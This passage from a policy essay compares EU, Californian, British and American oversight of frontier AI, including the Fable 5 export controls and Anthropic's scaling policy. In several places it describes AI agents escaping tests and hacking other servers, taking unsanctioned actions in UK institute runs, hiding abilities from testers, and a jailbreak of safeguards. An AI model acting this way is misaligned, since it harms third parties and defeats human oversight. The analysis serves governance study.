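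In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. Winter and Bullock say that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the cost threshold "more or less obsolete" in January 2025, because it had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system.

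DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the further training that turned the base model into R1. The figure also gives little indication of what the company spent on buying chips.

But SB 1047 would not have counted most of these costs either. It counted only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at market rates for rented computers. By that measure, DeepSeek's model was far below the threshold, and would have been even if the true figure were ten times higher.

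Counting operations gives the same result. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each fragment of text by the number of fragments in its training data, and then by six. For DeepSeek's base model, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, that is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The EU Act still allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, but SB 1047 had no equivalent provision.

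"Obsolete" is still too strong. American companies kept training models that cost more than $100 million, and if a new danger appears first in the most expensive models, SB 1047 would have covered it there. The bill would have missed cheaper models that can do the same thing some time later. Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $11 million in two years and under $4 million in three. A fixed cost threshold can therefore cover the first dangerous model, but it does little to stop the danger from spreading afterwards.

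Earlier versions of SB 1047 came closer to the agency-written definition that Winter and Bullock prefer. Legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Start-ups would not have had the same assurance if an agency could quickly lower the figure.

### Risks that are not on the list

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, but mostly leaves the method to the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

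Every company that signs must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Each company must also compile its own list of risks "that could stem from the model and be systemic". To do this, it starts from five very broad types, such as risks to public health or to "society as a whole", and considers past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This second requirement is a general principle written as a procedure, since it obliges companies to look for dangers that the drafters did not name.

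Companies also have to do some open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". These tests are part of analysing a risk that the company has already identified, and their stated purpose is to understand that risk better. A tester studying cyberattacks may well find something unrelated, but the clause does not clearly require anyone to explore a model without a particular risk in mind.

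The Code also sets looser rules for handling risks that a company adds itself. For the four named risks, the company must define measurable levels of capability and decide what safeguards each level needs. For other risks, it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This is reasonable, because there may be no known way to measure a new danger, but it gives the company more freedom to decide what is acceptable.

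Some failures fall outside the definition of systemic risk. According to the European Union's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Millions of people slowly coming to rely on bad advice from ordinary chatbots would probably not count. The risk must also affect the EU market significantly, either because the models are so widely used or because of their "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. Because "actual" effects are included, a harm that nobody could have foreseen can count once it has happened, although that is too late for the assessment before release.

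Other parts of the Code make it easier to correct an incomplete list. A company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and these could serve as signposts. It must also reassess its whole safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its risks are unacceptable. Finally, the Code asks companies to interpret its terms according to their purpose so that it stays "future-proof". That would make it hard for a company to excuse ignoring an obvious new danger on the grounds that it was not one of the four listed.

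### An attack during internal testing

A model can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. To see how far the European rules reach, suppose an American company is testing a new model in its own data centre, two months before a planned release in Europe. The model gets out of its test environment and, without being told to, breaks into another company's servers.

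The Act may not apply at all to a model that is still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", which seems to cover testing.

Other provisions, however, suggest that the Act applies before a model is released. Companies have to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and the reference to development would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. They also have to notify the Commission once they know that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Companies that sign the Code promise to manage risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if the risks are acceptable.

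Perhaps the most natural way to reconcile these provisions is to read them as covering the development of models that a company later releases. But if the company in the example cancelled the release because of the attack, it might escape duties that a more reckless company would face.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) closes part of this gap. A company that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act would probably apply to a company that used such a model to run its European offices, but probably not to one that was only testing it in California.

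Even if the Act applies, the company might not yet have examined the model thoroughly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must go through the Code's full risk management process when they make major deployment decisions, such as releasing a model. During development, the Code requires only lighter tests, at points the company chooses.

The Code is more helpful after the attack. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes cyberattacks, within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the company would have two days. Because the deadline depends on when the company finds out, a company that monitors its tests carelessly may report much later. Even if the Act didn't cover the model, the company might still have to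 reassess the safety of similar models it already sells in Europe because of the attack.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can now also send companies binding requests for information, test their models, and order them to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the European market.

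The request for information may be the most useful of these powers against unknown failure modes. An official who notices something odd in a report can ask the company about it, even if no reporting form covers it, and the company risks a fine if its answer is false or incomplete. The power to withdraw a model fills part of the gap in Winter and Bullock's proposal because it gives a named body the authority to act. But it applies only to the European market, so an official in Brussels could not use it to stop a test in California.

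Before regulators can respond to an unexpected failure, someone has to notice it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team for the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said that urgent deadlines took up all their time. They said it was "nobody's job" to follow the latest AI research and work out what it meant for the office, so they recommended a separate foresight unit. Work on Basel II had similarly stretched Britain's FSA. The 2026 amendments call for enough permanent technical staff but give no number, and they leave funding to the EU's normal budget process.

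Company employees are another source of warnings. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the Act, but as Winter and Bullock point out, it generally doesn't protect those who report a danger that breaks no law.

### What SB 53 requires

California tried again with a narrower law, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It imposes no general duty of care. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

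These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before releasing a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California's law is therefore clearer than the EU's about unreleased models.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophe much more narrowly. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve conduct the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. If criminals used a model for a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the total damage would be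 $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident on its list involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the invented attack, if the model broke into the servers openly and stole some data, and nobody was hurt, the company might not have to report it to California, but the European Code would require a report within five days.

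An employee could still tell the authorities, but might not be protected from retaliation. California already protected workers who report lawbreaking. SB 53 adds protection for reports of catastrophic danger, but Winter and Bullock note that it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. An engineer in the billing department who is the first to notice strange activity on the company's servers does not have this protection. Unknown failure modes are especially likely to be discovered by such employees, because a company cannot assign staff to a danger it has not thought of.

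From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can change these definitions and the thresholds in them, so each update will require a new law. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation.

SB 53 also gives companies considerable control over their own obligations. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own framework. It is easier to show that a company broke a precise promise than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, because researchers and journalists can compare them and criticise the vague ones.

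New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is also mainly a transparency law, though it requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It largely leaves open what the state should do if a company honestly reports a danger and releases the model anyway. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments have the experts and secure systems to use detailed reports, and would prefer that companies send them to the federal government.

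Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who should check AI companies' work. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, but it left open how strict the bodies' standards would be. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, leaving other laws to specify which companies must hire one.

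## British and American AI bodies acting with few rules

Neither Britain nor the United States has a national law like the EU's AI Act, and frontier developers face few binding rules in either country. Both governments rely mostly on bodies that test models, give advice or coordinate other agencies. "Radical Optionality", by Winter and Bullock, recommends roughly this order, with institutions before rules, so the two countries provide an early, imperfect test of it. Britain has gathered a good deal of expertise but given it no legal force. In June 2026, the American government forced a leading model off the market within hours, on evidence it did not publish.

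### Britain's five principles

Britain began with general principles. In March 2023 its government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a statement of planned policy) that set out five of them:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

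Ministers asked existing regulators to apply the principles within their own fields, using the powers they already had, rather than creating a new regulator. For instance, the medicines regulator would work out what safety means for software that reads scans, and the data protection regulator would decide what fairness means for software that screens job applicants. Ministers expected to later put regulators under a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles, but have not done so. In February 2024 they asked the main regulators to publish their plans and offered them £10 million to share.

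This approach works best for AI inside a familiar product, because the regulator already has inspectors, a statute and some idea of what can go wrong. No single regulator is responsible for general-purpose models. If a model broke into a company's servers without anyone asking it to, the data protection regulator could act if the servers held personal data. The police would struggle to act because Britain's main hacking offence, created in 1990, depends on what a person intended and knew. The white paper recognised that some risks would fall between regulators and proposed a central team in government to look for them, but someone would still need the power to fill any gaps the team found.

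### The AI Security Institute

The government put more effort into a new technical body, the AI Safety Institute. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched it at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million earlier that year. Its job was to test advanced models, do research on AI safety, and share what it learned with other governments and the public. Ministers said from the start that it was not a regulator. It is part of the science ministry and has no statute of its own, so it cannot demand access to a model, search a company's premises or delay a release.

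By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had worked at leading AI companies. Winter and Bullock assume that building a competent public body takes years. Britain's experience suggests that two years may be enough for a testing laboratory if the government pays technical staff well above normal civil service rates. A body that also had to inspect companies and defend its orders in court would probably take longer to build.

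The British institute got money sooner than it got access to models. At Bletchley the leading companies agreed that governments could test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet allowed it. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release. By 2026 such tests were no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the British institute among the groups that together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat that model's safeguards before its launch. The companies still decide what the institute can test and for how long.

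The institute has changed what it studies several times without anyone having to amend a law. Its first tests mostly checked whether models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. It later studied whether models hide their abilities from testers, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, added a team on criminal misuse and told it to stop working on bias and freedom of speech. The same flexibility that let staff take up new hazards also let ministers end work on a known one, which was less welcome.

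In July 2026 the institute tested whether AI systems take unsanctioned actions, meaning steps they have no permission to take. It counted 19 such actions in 122 runs, and all of them occurred in 10 of the runs. That is about 8% of runs, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. If the 19 actions had been spread at random across the 122 runs, about 18 runs would have had at least one. A system that took one unsanctioned action therefore seems to have been more likely to take another in the same run, so a monitor that stopped the system after the first could prevent many of the later ones.

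The institute can give a finding like this to the developer, which will often want to fix the problem. It can also publish the finding, warn the government's cyber security experts, or brief ministers. All of these depend on somebody else acting. If a company released the model anyway, no AI law would allow ministers to stop it, and a company that disliked a published result could refuse the institute access to its next model. One advantage of the institute's lack of powers is that engineers are likely to speak more openly to testers who cannot fine their employer.

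The Labour government elected in 2024 promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would remove the gaps between existing regulators, but it would need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work at the institute. Parliament would therefore have to decide whether to give the institute powers or keep it as an adviser that companies are willing to talk to.

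### CAISI and the June executive order

The American counterpart, CAISI, does much the same work with far less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements and writes technical guidance, but cannot order a company to do anything. Congress has not established it by statute, so an administration could close it fairly easily.

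On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but with classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government review period before a model's release. Developers could give officials access up to 30 days before release and agree with them on "trusted partners" who would get the model first. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department told one company that it needed a licence.

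### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Amazon's researchers reported a possible *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. According to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, Amazon told the government about it, and Anthropic thought this had triggered what followed.

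At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

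Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services will obtain an item.

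Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly routine for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that none had been this broad. Mayer Brown's lawyers found several other ways in which the letter was new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners.

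Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter. Anthropic said officials had told it only verbally about a jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. The company found that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and some of the executives may have too, since their firms could well have been using the model. But the government published no evidence against that conclusion.

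The department began easing its controls after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5, because talks had made "significant progress" and he judged the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

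Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted.

### The government's case

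Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congresswoman asked him about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the story, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said CAISI carries out such evaluations. He also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, did not need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments.

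Reasonable arguments support his side. If someone could use a jailbreak to make Fable 5 write attack code, every day of delay would have given attackers more time. Switching off a model can be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital. The government may also have had secret information, though Kessler did not claim this. The order led to a stronger filter at Anthropic and closer cooperation between the company and the government. Judged only on speed, the government did far better than the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank.

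In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no company could release a model, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak.

Even if the danger was real, restricting access by nationality was apparently a poor way to address it, because a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the letter while leaving the model available to more than 300 million Americans. The administration chose nationality because export law deals with foreigners. The *Economist*, in a leader reprinted in Mint, suspected that the administration had used the only tool it had, knowing the result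 would be a general ban.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the Pentagon, which Dean Ball described to Yascha Mounk in Persuasion. Ball drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan and later criticised the administration's treatment of the company. In June 2024 Anthropic signed a contract that let the military use Claude for classified work. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill people with no human involved. Trump's officials expanded the contract in July 2025 with essentially the same limits.

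That autumn Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, decided that the limits were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. Anthropic conceded some points but not those two. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude. When Ball spoke, nobody knew whether the ban covered all their work or only their work for the Pentagon. Mounk said the government usually reserves the label for companies such as Huawei, which he described as effectively controlled by the Chinese state.

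The Pentagon's argument deserves more weight than Ball gives it. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company's executives, and an army can hardly ask a supplier's permission during a war. Mounk worried about private individuals controlling technology with such consequences for national security. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse a contract it dislikes and buy from someone else, but not for requiring other companies to stop using Claude.

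The surveillance clause also shows why a company might want limits stricter than the law. American law restricts the government's collection of private data, but officials can buy much of it from commercial sellers, and analysing what they buy doesn't legally count as surveillance. Ball points out that this mattered less when the analysis took a human, because following an ordinary family wasn't worth the salary. The law's drafters could rely on that cost to protect people, but AI agents make the analysis almost free. This leaves a gap in the law, a clear case of misspecification, which Anthropic's contract had partly filled.

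### Flexible or arbitrary

Libertarians fear that officials with broad powers will use them against anyone they choose, and the two episodes are the best recent test of that fear. In both, officials took a power designed mainly for foreign threats and used it against an American company. That alone does not make the decisions arbitrary, since flexible institutions are meant to adapt old powers to new problems. It matters more whether there was a new hazard, whether the response fitted it, and whether the company could find out how to put things right.

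The Pentagon's decision does worse on these questions. Nobody had reported a new danger in Claude, and Anthropic was refusing to change terms that the same administration had accepted months earlier. The export controls at least followed a technical report about a model with real hacking ability. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request, which makes it less likely that the controls came from a grudge over the Pentagon dispute, as some people suspected. Anthropic, however, received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

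The weakness in the Fable 5 case was mostly procedural. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick 12 questions in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler's later answer about "is informed" letters doesn't fully answer that last question, because Lutnick had also cited the emerging technology power.

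Outside checks on the order were slow. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, but Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful. In his final letter, he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Other developers did not learn what would get their own models banned.

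When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with the voluntary system, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". The order of 2 June had therefore become less voluntary within two weeks, although its text had not changed.

The lack of rules seems to have caused much of this trouble. Just Security's analysis suggests that a government unwilling to regulate AI more broadly may be left with only private, one-off orders. A short statute could have allowed a temporary emergency order, subject to quick review by a judge, once CAISI's director had signed a finding that explained the danger. The model would have gone offline just as quickly, and Anthropic would have known what it had to answer. Mayer Brown's lawyers also describe how the department could move from an order to a rule under existing law, by identifying the technical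 features that worry it and publishing a control that applies to every developer.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next steps relied on cooperation. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

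Trump posted the text online, and Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) quotes parts of it. Auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The first promise is broad enough to cover failures nobody has described, but it leaves out harm from a system that does what its designers wanted, such as a companion chatbot built to keep lonely people talking. The second is narrower and plainly reflects the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

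On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael. Companies now have to discuss their weaknesses with Michael, who was recently in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and had tried to rewrite its contract.

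As far as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'* could establish in October, the Force has no legal power to give orders, no role in enforcing the accord, and apparently no budget of its own. It must report on the risks and on what the federal government should do within 120 days, which means by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. It is a temporary committee of busy officials, though its members run agencies with large powers. At its first meeting it adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, as RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports. The advisers supply some of the technical knowledge that the Force's leaders lack.

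According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton argues that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI, and he rejects a pause in development. These laws set out general principles and are much older than AI, so his position combines a flexible body with broad duties that courts already enforce.

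One incident shows the limits of his approach. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests. Officials lost some time, but nobody was injured or sold a faulty product, so neither kind of law offers an obvious claim. Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that the government told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. A phone call is a sensible response to a small and strange failure, but it depends on the company being willing and somebody noticing the problem. Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reports partly because problems can go unnoticed. Even so, the visa incident might fall outside the task force's charter, which covers security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times'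 *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Democrats in Congress doubted that a task force could replace enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Trump created the task force by announcement, and he or his successor could end it the same way.

### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department can bring cases as well as make recommendations. On 13 October it set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force through an internal memorandum, which it made public on 5 November. Two senior officials chair the task force, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to the National Law Review's (2026) account of the memorandum, the task force will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep offices from duplicating work and recommend priorities. It will also deal with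 Clayton's group, coordinate the department's own lawsuits, and write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance.

The memorandum creates no new offences. It mostly concerns people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies, criminal gangs and fraudsters, and is less useful when a system causes harm that nobody intended. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an AI investigation and again before bringing charges. They don't seem to need its approval, but the National Law Review expects the extra step to slow them down and give companies' lawyers another chance to argue their case.

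The new group also takes over the work of an earlier task force. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the order that directed the attorney general to create that task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same office may therefore be prosecuting the misuse of AI while trying to strike down state laws such as California's, with no federal reporting law ready to replace them.

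The table compares the bodies. "None announced" means that the government has not publicly given the body its own budget.

| Body | Legal basis | Orders it can give | Expertise | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry, no statute of its own | None | Over 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year |
| CAISI | Part of a federal laboratory, no statute of its own | None | A small team of testers | About a tenth of Britain's |
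| Commerce's export control bureau | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Licence requirements, with criminal penalties | Export officials, with CAISI for AI | $122 million for enforcement, seeking $301 million |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement and a charter | None | Senior officials and science advisers | None announced |
| Justice Department task force | Internal memorandum | None of its own, but the department can prosecute | Prosecutors and the FBI | None announced |

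The bodies with the most technical knowledge cannot give orders, and the body that gave the most drastic order relied on another office to understand the model. This division works only if officials with power must listen to the testers before they act. Lutnick did not have to obtain a finding from CAISI on 12 June, let alone publish one.

### Deadlines for a voluntary promise

For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies, and the White House announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls, including some to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards,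 and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the standards they will presumably check. The companies will choose and pay the auditors and also write the standards. Financial auditors depend on the companies they examine too, but they apply accounting rules that others wrote, and in the United States they answer to a public regulator. An AI auditor with neither independent rules nor a regulator would find it hard to tell an important client that its controls were poor. The government could help cheaply by asking CAISI to draft a common minimum standard and publishing which companies met it.

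A company that missed the deadlines would break no law, but it might still face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the Force's leaders, can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and a public safety promise that a company never meant to keep could count as deception. Companies also know how quickly the Commerce Department can act. These threats may well persuade them to hire auditors on time, but they do not establish which official an auditor should call after finding something strange in January, or what that official may then do.

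## Safety policies written by Anthropic and OpenAI

The White House accord leaves each company to write its own minimum standards by the end of January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety policies of this kind since 2023. These policies are somewhat like military doctrine in that the company says in advance what it will do when one of its models becomes capable of something dangerous. But an enemy tests an army's doctrine, while an AI company writes its own policy, decides when it applies and bears the burden of following it.

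### A trigger, a test and a safeguard

Both companies built their policies around if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays release or development if it needs more time to prepare them. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on such a commitment, because someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than some testing.

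Karnofsky's main example of a trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no special expertise. He suggests that the trigger be met if the model would give this person more than, say, a 10% chance of success.

The ideal test would ask one group of novices to build the weapon with the model's help and another to try with only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Testers could instead give both groups equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most testers asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these is much easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that fails is probably safe in this respect, but passing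 is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

The company must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights. A company that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. It would probably have to pause development when tests suggested that the trigger was near. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he wanted regulation to follow.

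### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the safety levels of biology laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic hoped to define them once it knew more, and promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below.

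In October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin and required full assessments every six months instead of every three. It said that specific tests quickly became outdated and could miss new risks. Anthropic's rules became more general, although Schuett and colleagues expect AI rules to become more specific with experience.

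One important strength of Anthropic's policy was that it required higher safeguards even when the company was unsure whether a model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* quotes the rule, which applied if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. On 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), the company applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it. It added filters against weapons advice and stronger protection for the model's weights. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had waited when they were in doubt. It probably helped that Anthropic had begun preparing while its best model was still below the threshold.

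But Anthropic had weakened its promises twice in the previous eight weeks. On 31 March it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. A forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised it for changing an earlier commitment. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it was only treating Claude Opus 4 as a level 3 model.

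On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard. It no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any employee working for a foreign state. The earlier version had made an exception only for the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from theft. That may well be right, but it seems to have been just as true a year earlier.

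### How version 3.0 changed the pledge

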